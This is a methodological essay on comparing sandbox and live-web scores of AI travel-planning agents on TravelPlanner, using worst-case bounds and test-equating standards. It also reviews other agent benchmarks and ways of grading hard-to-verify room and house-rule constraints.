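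The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind for problems such as surveys that some people don't answer. An analyst fills in the missing answers in the least and most favourable ways and reports the range. A larger sample shrinks a margin of error, but running ATLAS on a thousand live queries without checking the rooms would leave this range about as wide.

The same calculation for all three systems, on their third live plans, gives:

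| Method | Plans that passed the reduced test | Floor on the full test (%) | Ceiling on the full test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 151 | 29.4 | 83.9 |
| ReAct | 106 | 4.4 | 58.9 |
| Monolithic agent | 49 | 0 | 27.2 |

ATLAS's lowest possible score on the full test is above the monolithic agent's highest possible score, so ATLAS's plans would have scored higher whatever rooms the two systems had booked. However, the gap between those two scores is only four plans, and it depends on the count of 98.

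The ranges for ATLAS and ReAct overlap, so the published results don't rule out that ReAct matched ATLAS. But it could have done so only by booking suitable rooms far more often than ATLAS, which is unlikely because neither system's table of lodgings included room types or house rules.

ATLAS's sandbox score of 44.4% also falls inside its live range, so even after two rounds of feedback, its live plans might have scored lower on the full test than its sandbox plans did. The first live plans would have scored lower, because they could have reached at most 26.1% even if every room had been suitable.

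Choi and colleagues could narrow the range without new runs by publishing which queries passed. Only 82 queries were unaffected, so at least 69 of the affected queries must have passed, and the floor could be as high as 82 plans, or 45.6%. If affected and unaffected queries passed at the same rate, *n* would be about 82 and the floor about 38%.

Assumptions about the rooms can also narrow the range, if readers find them believable. If half of all listings met any given room constraint and ATLAS booked without regard to rooms, a plan would have a 50% chance of meeting one missing constraint and a 25% chance of meeting two. If pass rates were also equal for affected and unaffected queries, the score on the full test would be about 56%.

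Looking up the listings would be better than assuming. If someone checked a random 40 of those 82 plans and found suitable rooms in 24, the estimate for the full test would be about 66%, with a 95% range of roughly 61% to 71%. The evaluator would have to save each listing page during the experiment, since the host might change the rules later. If a page didn't mention the rule, that plan's result would stay unknown, and some of the worst-case range would remain.

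### What exam designers require

Testing organisations face a similar problem whenever they write a new version of an exam. American practice follows the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish jointly. The current edition dates from 2014 and has been free to read since 2021, according to the *Testing Standards* page of NCME, one of the three associations.

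The strictest way to relate two versions is equating, a statistical adjustment that makes their scores interchangeable. It corrects for one version turning out slightly harder than the designers intended. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives six requirements:

- Both versions measure the same construct.
- Test-takers sit them under the same conditions.
- Both versions have equal and high reliability, meaning that their scores contain little random error.
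- A test-taker at any level of ability has no reason to prefer one version.
- The conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers the designers use to calculate it.
- Converting a score from one version to the other and back returns the original score.

Moses treats these as ideals that real exams rarely meet in full. TravelPlanner's sandbox and live versions fall far short of several of them. The live version drops the test of room constraints and adds a test of whether the agent can cope with search results that a language model may have made up. The conditions of measurement also changed, including the instructions, the scoring procedure and the aids.

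Adding a fixed number of points to a live score also doesn't give the sandbox score, because ATLAS's first live plans scored far below its sandbox plans and ReAct's did not. A developer with a system like ATLAS would prefer the sandbox, while one with ReAct would have little reason to prefer either setting.

A more flexible conversion adjusts for the spread of the scores as well as their average. If *x* is a score on version *X*, its equivalent on version *Y* is

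$$l(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x - \mu_X)$$

where *μ* is the mean score on each version and *σ* is the standard deviation. Only ATLAS and ReAct have published scores on both versions of TravelPlanner. With their first live plans, the formula converts PMC's sandbox score of 23.3% into a live score of 21.7%. With their third plans, it gives 61.8%. Neither figure is worth much, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly, and PMC has no live score to check it against.

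Exam designers often use common items, which are questions that appear in both versions of an exam. Moses traces the method to the SAT, the American college admissions test, which adopted it in 1941. Suppose one class averages 70 on version *X*, another averages 60 on version *Y*, and both average 15 out of 20 on the common questions. The classes seem equally able, so version *Y* is probably about 10 points harder.

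The 82 queries that lost no constraints would be poor common items for TravelPlanner, because common items should represent the whole test and none of these queries has a room constraint or comes from the hard level. The National Academies, which advise the US government, similarly say that item response theory, a statistical method that places individual questions on a shared scale, works only if the questions all cover the same material and a large, representative group has answered them.

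A question shared by two versions of an exam is identical in both, but when a TravelPlanner query moves from the sandbox to live data, the flights, prices and search tools change and only the request stays the same. *Comparisons Require Stability*, a note on measuring change between tests, advises eliminating or controlling every change except the one under study. The 82 queries control only for the missing constraints.

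The simplest way to link two tests is to give both to the same test-takers. This works better with agents than with students, who get tired and learn from the first test before they take the second. A researcher can start an agent afresh for each run. Choi and colleagues already ran ATLAS and ReAct on both versions, so they don't need to adjust statistically for different test-takers, but they do need runs that change fewer things at once.

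### The missing control run

The most useful addition would be a sandbox run with the same reduced constraints as the live version, the same limit of five follow-up searches, and no feedback. This would provide an intermediate condition between the two for which Choi and colleagues published first-plan scores. A second new run would add feedback in the sandbox.

| Run | Data | Room constraints | Rounds of feedback | ATLAS's final pass rate |
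|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sandbox | Sandbox | Kept | 0 | 44.4% |
| Reduced sandbox | Sandbox | Removed | 0 | Not reported |
| Live, first plan | Live web | Removed | 0 | 26.1% |
| Reduced sandbox with feedback | Sandbox | Removed | 2 | Not reported |
| Live, third plan | Live web | Removed | 2 | 83.9% |

The difference between the full and reduced sandbox runs would measure the effect of exclusion, including any change in how the agents plan. The difference between the reduced sandbox run and the first live plan would measure the effect of the live data and tools. For example, if the reduced sandbox score were 50%, exclusion would have raised the score by about 6 points, and the live data and tools would have lowered it by about 24.

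If agents received feedback in both settings, the evaluator could also test whether they use it better on the live web. They might, since an agent that has to replace a restaurant has far more options there. But feedback would have fewer problems to fix in the sandbox, which has no invented search results.

To match the live version, the evaluator would have to hide the room type and house rules from the agent, remove both from its instructions and switch off the two checks. The requests should still include wishes about rooms, as the live ones probably did. Deleting those wishes in another run would show whether they influence an agent that has no information about rooms.

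The live version apparently scored agents on the minimum stay without giving them a field for it, so the evaluator should test this constraint separately by running the reduced sandbox with and without that field. Otherwise, some of the apparent effect of the live web could come from the missing field.

Running the control on all 180 queries, one after another, would take about a day and a half. Choi and colleagues report that ATLAS typically takes about 6 minutes in the sandbox for a three-day trip and 15 minutes for a longer one. The total would be somewhat longer if a few queries ran far over those times.

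A single run might be too imprecise, though. Suppose removing the room constraints turned 20 failures into passes, while random variation turned 10 passes into failures. The score would rise by 5.6 points with a standard error of about 3, which is weak evidence of a real effect. With the same proportions on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test queries, the standard error would fall to about 1.3 points. The evaluator could also repeat the validation run several times to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

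The control wouldn't separate every cause, because the live data, prices, search prompts and hallucination check would still change together. An evaluator could test the budgets separately by resetting them based on the cost of real plans, as Xie and colleagues did for the sandbox.

### Comparisons that still hold

The National Academy of Education's *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* (2020) considers an exam that some students take under strict time limits and others take with extra time and support. Scores can be comparable within each group, but not between the two.

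ATLAS, ReAct and the monolithic agent all faced the same reduced test in the live experiment, so their live scores can be compared with each other. ATLAS's 25-point lead over ReAct on the third plan is therefore still meaningful, at least for requests where rooms don't matter.

Even this comparison depends on when the systems ran. The live experiment lasted two weeks, and prices and search results can change in that time. If one system had run in the first week and another in the second, they might have been tested on somewhat different data. To reduce this difference, an evaluator could run all the systems on one query before moving on to the next.

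Each system's improvement from one live plan to the next is also a sound comparison, since the tools and constraints stayed the same.

The sandbox comparisons remain valid as well. ATLAS's 44.4% and PMC's 23.3% come from the same database and the full set of constraints.

Live and sandbox scores can't be ranked together. ATLAS's live score of 83.9% is higher than the 62.8% that Wu and colleagues' small trained model reached on the sandbox test queries, but that model had to meet the full constraints and got no corrections from the grader. ATLAS's comparable score is the 35.0% it reached on the sandbox test queries.

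## Ways to keep the constraints on real data

Choi and colleagues left the room constraints out of their live test because their search didn't return the attributes. Other researchers have kept such constraints on real data by grading the results by hand, checking the facts in a saved copy of the data, or writing programs that look up the current answer at scoring time. A grader can also answer "undetermined" when it can't find a fact, which lets the evaluator keep a constraint that can only sometimes be checked.

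### Grading by hand

Three years before ATLAS, *WebShop* (Yao, Chen et al., 2022) moved a benchmark from a sandbox to live websites without dropping any kind of requirement.

WebShop's sandbox is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon in five categories: fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food. The agent receives an instruction, such as to buy black-and-blue sneakers that have puffy soles, suit rainy weather and cost less than $90. It searches the shop, opens product pages, selects options such as size or colour, and buys one item.

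To score purchases automatically, Yao and colleagues labelled the products with hidden attributes, short phrases such as "waterproof" that the agent never sees as labels. They extracted candidate phrases from the product texts, removed the unclear ones by hand and kept 670. The reward for a purchase is

$$r = t \times \frac{a + o + b}{A + O + 1}$$

Here *A* and *O* are the numbers of attributes and options that the instruction asks for, and *a* and *o* are how many of them the chosen product has. The term *b* is 1 if the product's price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor *t* is 1 for the right type of product and lower for the wrong one, such as plant-based meat when the instruction asks for butter. A purchase is a success only if *r* = 1.

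The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (black and blue) and a price limit. An $80 waterproof black-and-blue pair with hard soles would meet three of the four requirements and score 0.75, which doesn't count as a success.

Products on a live site don't come with these labels, so the script can't calculate the reward. Yao and colleagues ran three agents on amazon.com and ebay.com with 100 of the test instructions and scored each purchase by hand, using the same formula. The simplest, a rule baseline, pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result. The second learned by imitating human shoppers, and the third was trained the same way, then with reinforcement learning.

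| Success rate (%) | Sandbox | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 9.6 | 19 | 7 |
| Imitation | 29.1 | 27 | 21 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 28.7 | 25 | 21 |
| People | 59.6 (experts) | 65 (crowd workers) | 40 (crowd workers) |

The trained agents did nearly as well on Amazon as in the sandbox. One agent's success rate fell from 28.7% in the sandbox to 25% on Amazon, but with only 100 instructions the standard error is about 4 points, so the drop could be chance. The same agent's 6-point lead over the baseline on Amazon could also be chance, but its 14-point lead on eBay is about three times the standard error of that difference. The baseline probably improved on Amazon because Amazon's search engine is better than the sandbox's.

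eBay made some instructions harder to satisfy and probably made others impossible. It doesn't allow some categories of product, such as food, which is one of WebShop's five. Its search engine also seemed weaker and sometimes found nothing for a long instruction. Yao and colleagues don't mention removing any instructions for this reason, or say how many were affected. If 15 of the 100 had no solution on eBay, the best possible score would be 85%, and the agent's 21 successes would be 25% of the instructions it could have satisfied.

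People searched the same two sites as the agents, and their success rate was 25 points lower on eBay than on Amazon. This suggests that the site itself was a large part of the reason for the low scores on eBay. If people had done equally well on both sites, weaknesses in the agents would be the more likely explanation.

Changing the grader can also change the scores. When Yao and colleagues regraded 200 human purchases from the sandbox by hand, the average reward rose from 74.9 to 76.3 out of 100 for average workers and from 81.5 to 89.9 for experts. A person accepts "easy carry" as a match for "lightweight", but the script doesn't. The agent trained with reinforcement learning averaged 62.4 in the sandbox and 65.9 on Amazon, and a more generous grader could account for the whole increase. An evaluator can check for this by grading a sample of the sandbox results by hand.

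The main drawback is time. Crowd workers took an average of 815 seconds, nearly 14 minutes, to complete one instruction on a live site, though grading a finished purchase should be quicker. In the ATLAS live experiment, people would have had to check 141 room constraints for each of three systems on each of three attempts. That makes 1,269 checks, or about 63 hours at three minutes each. Grading only the final plans would take about 21 hours. This is manageable for one paper but not for training, which needs scores for a great many attempts.

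### Frozen copies of real data

If the evaluator saves a copy of the data, people have to check the facts only once, and a script can then score any number of agents. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to TravelPlanner that does this. It uses 8,210 documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States, collected mostly in autumn 2025 from sources such as travel sites and forums. The agent searches this collection instead of the live web and has to deal with outdated opinions and conflicting reviews.

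A language model extracted facts from documents into a database that the agent can't see, and people checked every entry against its source. A script compares each detail in the agent's itinerary with this database. It requires an exact match for numbers and times, such as a train's departure, and a close match for names.

VeriTrip keeps a room-type constraint on real data. Its hotel records come from the Chinese travel site Ctrip and include room types and hotel policies. The agent has to state the type of room it has chosen, and the script checks that at least one room matches the traveller's preference for a double, twin, single or family room. The sample query also has a field for pets, but none of the listed checks covers this house rule.

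VeriTrip still has exclusions. Restaurant details were hard to find on web pages, so Xu and colleagues gave the agent separate tools for them. The benchmark checks whether meals match the traveller's preferences but not whether the restaurant details are correct. Xu and colleagues also discarded any query for which the documents lacked enough evidence. Every remaining query can therefore be fully satisfied, but none depends on hard-to-find attributes. Readers would need to know how many queries they discarded to judge how much this matters.

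The budget check is also unclear. The paper's sample code allows a plan to exceed the budget by 50%, while its list of constraints allows 10%. On a $2,000 budget, a $2,900 plan would pass the check in the code but fail the one in the list.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2024 and 2025. On complex queries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 68.6% of its details correct and a score of 50.0% for meeting preferences. When a first search failed, agents often relied on memory instead of searching again. Checking their answers against the hidden database revealed the details they had made up.

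#### Pages made for the test

In *WorldTravel*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built more than 2,000 imitation web pages for 150 trips in five European cities. They gathered real opening hours, prices and visitor advice, had a language model write pages based on these facts, and reviewed the results by hand. They then marked some time slots as sold out, often leaving only one itinerary that works.

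The agent receives screenshots of the pages and must read each requirement from them, such as a museum's remaining entry times. The team wrote the pages, so it could make sure every necessary fact appeared somewhere in them. A small function then checks each constraint, and a trip has more than 15 constraints on average. The only lodging constraint is to choose the right hotel from several candidates, for instance the one in the city centre.

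GPT-5.2, the best of the models tested, produced a workable schedule for 32.7% of the trips when given the information as text and 19.3% when given screenshots. People managed 77.9% on a sample of 30 trips. For the 30 most tightly scheduled trips, the team also gave models a structured list of all the timing facts. GPT-5.2 scored 36.7% with or without the list, so its failures on those trips weren't due to missing facts.

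An evaluator could use the same comparison for room constraints. If agents fail when the house rules are on the listing page but succeed when the rules are in the search results, they have trouble finding the rules. If they fail in both cases, they have trouble planning around them.

*WorldTravel* also includes an experiment similar to the one missing from the ATLAS paper. The team told models to ignore costs and hotel choice, then compared how many schedules met all the timing constraints with and without this instruction.

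| Workable schedules out of 150 | All constraints in the instructions | Timing constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 49 | 50 |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro, text | 13 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2, screenshots | 29 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, screenshots | 12 | 9 |

The score covered only timing in both conditions, so any real difference must come from how the models planned. The number of successful schedules more than doubled for ByteDance's Doubao but hardly changed for GPT-5.2. Removing constraints from an agent's instructions can therefore affect how well it meets the remaining ones, and the effect may differ enough between models to change their ranking. *WorldTravel* tested different constraints from TravelPlanner's, so these figures don't show how much ATLAS gained.

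#### Saved answers from tools

The TravelBench benchmark saves the answers of search tools instead of web pages. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (*Beyond Itinerary Planning*, 2025) built it from people's requests to Amap, Alibaba's map service. The number of requests differs between versions of the paper. The third version has 500 that an agent can complete alone, 500 that require asking the user questions, and 100 that it can't complete.

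Several models worked on the requests with ten real tools, including searches for places, flights and trains. Cheng and colleagues saved about 200,000 of the tools' responses. If an agent later makes a call that isn't in this cache, a language model writes a response based on the eight most similar saved ones.

The cache covered fewer than half of the calls on requests that require questions for each of the four models Cheng and colleagues measured, although they write that it covers most calls. GPT-5.1 received a saved response for 23% of its calls on those requests and 41% on the requests it could complete alone. Across both sets, a language model wrote more than two thirds of the responses GPT-5.1 received.

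The average scores still came within about 0.3 points of those with live tools. That is good evidence that the cache works for comparing models overall, but weaker evidence that any one response is true. If a simulated response includes a made-up rule about pets, the agent can't detect it. The grader probably can't either, because it is a language model that scores planning, use of information and presentation from the conversation and its tool responses, without checking each attribute against a separate record.

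Qwen-Plus had the best overall score, 76.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.1 with 75.0. The ranking was different for the impossible requests, which lack a necessary tool, necessary information or a clear aim. The agent has to mark these as unsolvable with a fixed label. Kimi K2 did so for 94% of them, GPT-5.1 for 80% and DeepSeek-V3.2 for only 51%, although DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest scores on the other two sets.

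The instruction to use this label seems to appear only with the impossible requests. If so, an agent that always used the label would score 100% on those requests and lose no points on the others. The paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* avoid this problem.

#### A fixed store of places

*ATLAS-Bench* (Zhang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) also used Amap data. It is unrelated to the ATLAS travel agent. The benchmark has 1,200 requests for a nearby place, such as a quiet restaurant that is open now and has parking. The agent searches ATLASBox, a fixed store of attributes and reviews for about 425,000 places in three Chinese districts.

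Zhang and colleagues started from places that users had looked at or navigated to, and wrote only requirements that the stored attributes or reviews could support. They kept subjective requirements such as quietness, which a language model grader judges from reviews. The grader looks up evidence for each requirement of each recommended place. It agreed with human experts on 93% of 201 sampled places, with a kappa of 0.89.

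The results depend on whether the evaluator values caution or coverage.

| Measure (%) | GPT-6-Luna | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, counted only in acceptable recommendations | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| Answers without factual errors | 95.6 | 83.7 |
| Possible requests with at least one acceptable recommendation | 67.3 | 85.3 |

GPT-6-Luna recommended an average of 1.25 places per request, while GLM-5.3 recommended 3.07. GPT-6-Luna made fewer mistakes but left more users without a usable answer.

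Another 196 requests contain contradictory requirements, so the right answer is that no place qualifies. On average across all the model configurations, agents recognised this in 87.5% of cases in the district with the most places and 75.6% in the one with the fewest.

All four benchmarks can give every agent nearly the same information, but that information becomes outdated. Xu and colleagues warn that their results don't extend to live booking, where prices change and rooms sell out.

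### A third verdict

Most of these graders have to decide whether a constraint was met even when the evidence is missing. A grader with a third option, "undetermined", doesn't have to assume that something a listing doesn't mention is either allowed or forbidden.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a model's reasoning while it works and gives each rule one of three verdicts: true, false or undetermined. A check returns "unknown" if it lacks the information it needs. For example, if a travel agent hasn't yet opened a listing, the pet rule is undetermined, but it may become true or false a few steps later.

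When the agent finishes, the evaluator has to decide how to treat any rule that is still undetermined. Bhat and colleagues define a compliant run as one in which no rule is ever false, so a plan with an unknown pet policy would comply. Their stated goal is stricter, since the system should answer only if every rule is satisfied. Under the looser definition, a missing rule again counts as permission, as it did in ATLAS's prompts.

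For a finished plan *p* with constraints *C<sub>p</sub>*, a grader can keep the three cases apart:

$$v(p) = \begin{cases} \text{failed} & \text{if any } c \in C_p \text{ is false} \\ \text{passed} & \text{if every } c \in C_p \text{ is true} \\ \text{undetermined} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A plan that exceeds its budget fails even if the pet policy is unknown, because no answer about pets could save it.

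The grader can then check what the agent told the traveller. Zhang and colleagues do this for preferences but not for mandatory requirements. They call a recommendation "acceptable" if the place meets every mandatory requirement and the agent says which preferences it couldn't meet or confirm. If a user wants to spend around ¥60, a restaurant that costs ¥80 is acceptable as long as the agent mentions the price. If the agent leaves out the price, or has no evidence for a mandatory requirement, the recommendation is unacceptable.

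Whether an agent gets credit for honesty therefore depends on whether a requirement is mandatory or a preference. That distinction isn't always clear. Human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89% of 133 requirements.

Suppose an evaluator also applies three verdicts to house rules. One hundred travellers want to bring a dog, and another hundred want to have a friend visit their flat. After the agent writes its plans, people read the page of every listing it chose. All the figures are invented.

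| Outcome | Dogs | Visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Passed: the listing allows it and the plan meets every other constraint | 44 | 9 |
| Failed: the listing forbids it | 12 | 3 |
| Failed: the plan broke another constraint | 20 | 20 |
| Undetermined, and the agent told the traveller | 15 | 41 |
| Undetermined, and the agent didn't say so | 9 | 27 |

For dogs, the evaluator would report 44% passed, 32% failed and 24% undetermined. For visitors, it would report 9% passed, 23% failed and 68% undetermined. If the evaluator excluded both constraints, the agent would score 80% on each set.

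The true share of suitable plans is between 44% and 68% for dogs. For visitors it is between 9% and 77%, which is too wide a range to tell us much about whether the flats were suitable. The agent told the traveller about the uncertainty in about 60% of the unclear cases for each constraint (15 of 24 for dogs and 41 of 68 for visitors). An evaluator could therefore keep the constraint on visitors as a test of honesty, even though it can be checked too rarely to test planning.

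If the evaluator needs a single number, each undetermined plan with an honest warning can earn partial credit *w*:

$$S = \frac{\text{passed} + w \times \text{undetermined with a warning}}{\text{all plans}}$$

With *w* = 0.5, the agent would score 51.5% for dogs and 29.5% for visitors. If *w* were 1, an agent would have no reason to look for a flat that clearly allows dogs, because a warning would score just as high. The choice of *w* is otherwise arbitrary, so the evaluator should publish the counts too.

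An agent should get credit for the warning only if the listing doesn't state the rule. If "No pets" appears on the page and the agent reports that it couldn't confirm the pet policy, it has failed to read the page, and the plan should fail. The evaluator also needs to separate listings that omit the rule from pages that the grader couldn't open, because otherwise a broken grader would look like missing information.

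### Looking up the answer at scoring time

A frozen copy of web data can't be used to test whether an agent finds what is true today. Some benchmarks from 2026 instead keep the question fixed and use a program to find the current answer.

*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the constraints on real data for financial questions, such as a company's closing share price on the latest trading day. Each question has fixed wording, a short program that gets the answer from a professional data service, and a rule for how closely the agent's answer must match. The programs run every day without a person or a language model and save each answer with its date. The agent has only ordinary web search, so it must find the same fact using different tools from the grader's.

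Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers changed. An agent that repeated the previous day's correct answers would have failed 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest in the main test with 76.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 74.5%.

LiveSearch also leaves questions out. The pool for the three-day study has 153 questions, but only about 110 have an answer on a given day. For example, a stock may not have had any large trades. Wang and colleagues omit the unanswerable questions for that day but keep them in the pool, and they treat the rate of missing answers as something to report. Choi and colleagues published no such rate for the room constraints.

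Sources can disagree even when the answer is current. Some agents gave the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds as 1.247%, from an aggregator site, while the official value was 1.2439%. A travel grader would face the same problem if two booking sites listed the same flat with different house rules, so the evaluator has to decide in advance which site to treat as correct.

Individual results also vary more than the averages do. In a separate comparison of 85 questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 correctly on 14 September and 57 on 16 September, but 11 answers had changed from correct to wrong and 11 from wrong to correct. Some of these changes came from the agent rather than the data, because its accuracy also changed on questions whose correct answers were the same on both dates.

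The data service is proprietary, so outside researchers can't run the programs. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes a method that reads websites directly. For a question about tomorrow, the code calculates the date, opens the right site in an automated browser and reads the answer from the page. The method needs no data service, but a change in the page's layout can break the code, as happened to the grader in OSWorld.

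*LiveWeb-IE* (2026) avoids most of the upkeep by asking for facts that should stay the same even when a site's design changes. The agent must still read the live page, but the grader can use a stored answer. This approach would suit room type, since an entire flat seldom becomes a shared room, but not prices or availability.

*BaRA* (2026) tests agents that collect data from live websites. The evaluators capture each site once, at a recorded time, and score every method against that copy, which is not given to the methods. This makes the scoring consistent, but an agent that visited the site on another day may have found different content.

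Checking travel lodging requires a more general program than LiveSearch's, because each financial question has one answer, while a travel plan can name any of thousands of listings. The program would have to take the chosen listing as input, open its page, read the relevant field and compare it with the request. If the field were missing, the program should return "undetermined". None of these benchmarks does this for room types or house rules.

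### Choosing between them

| Option | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Constraint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, as in ATLAS | Live data | Low, since the data changes | Low | 279 of TravelPlanner's 420 hard constraints |
| Grading by hand, as in WebShop | Live sites | Low, and graders may disagree | People's time for every new result | Anything a person can find |
| Frozen pages or records, as in VeriTrip, WorldTravel and ATLAS-Bench | Mostly real facts that grow old | High | High at first, then low | Attributes in the copy |
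| Saved tool responses, as in TravelBench | Partly real, partly simulated | High | Moderate | Broad, but without a check of each attribute |
| A third verdict | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Slightly more grading | All constraints, some of them undetermined |
| Looking up the answer, as in LiveSearch | Current data | High for rescoring, low for new runs | Programs to maintain, and perhaps paid data | Attributes that a program can read |

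A frozen copy is the most practical choice for training an agent, because training requires many consistent scores that are easy to produce. Testing whether an agent works on today's web requires live data, and evaluators can combine several of the other methods.

To keep TravelPlanner's room constraints, the evaluator would first have to give the agents a tool that opens listing pages. When an agent delivered a plan, the evaluator would save the page of every listing in it. A program could then check room types, which booking sites usually store in a fixed field. People could read the house rules and mark each one as met, broken or undetermined.

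The ATLAS live experiment had 64 room-type constraints and 77 room-rule constraints. For the final plans of all three systems, the program would do 192 room-type checks and people would do 231 room-rule checks. At three minutes each, the human checks would take less than 12 hours, or about twice that if two people read every page. Trips with several stops would take longer because each stop has its own listing.
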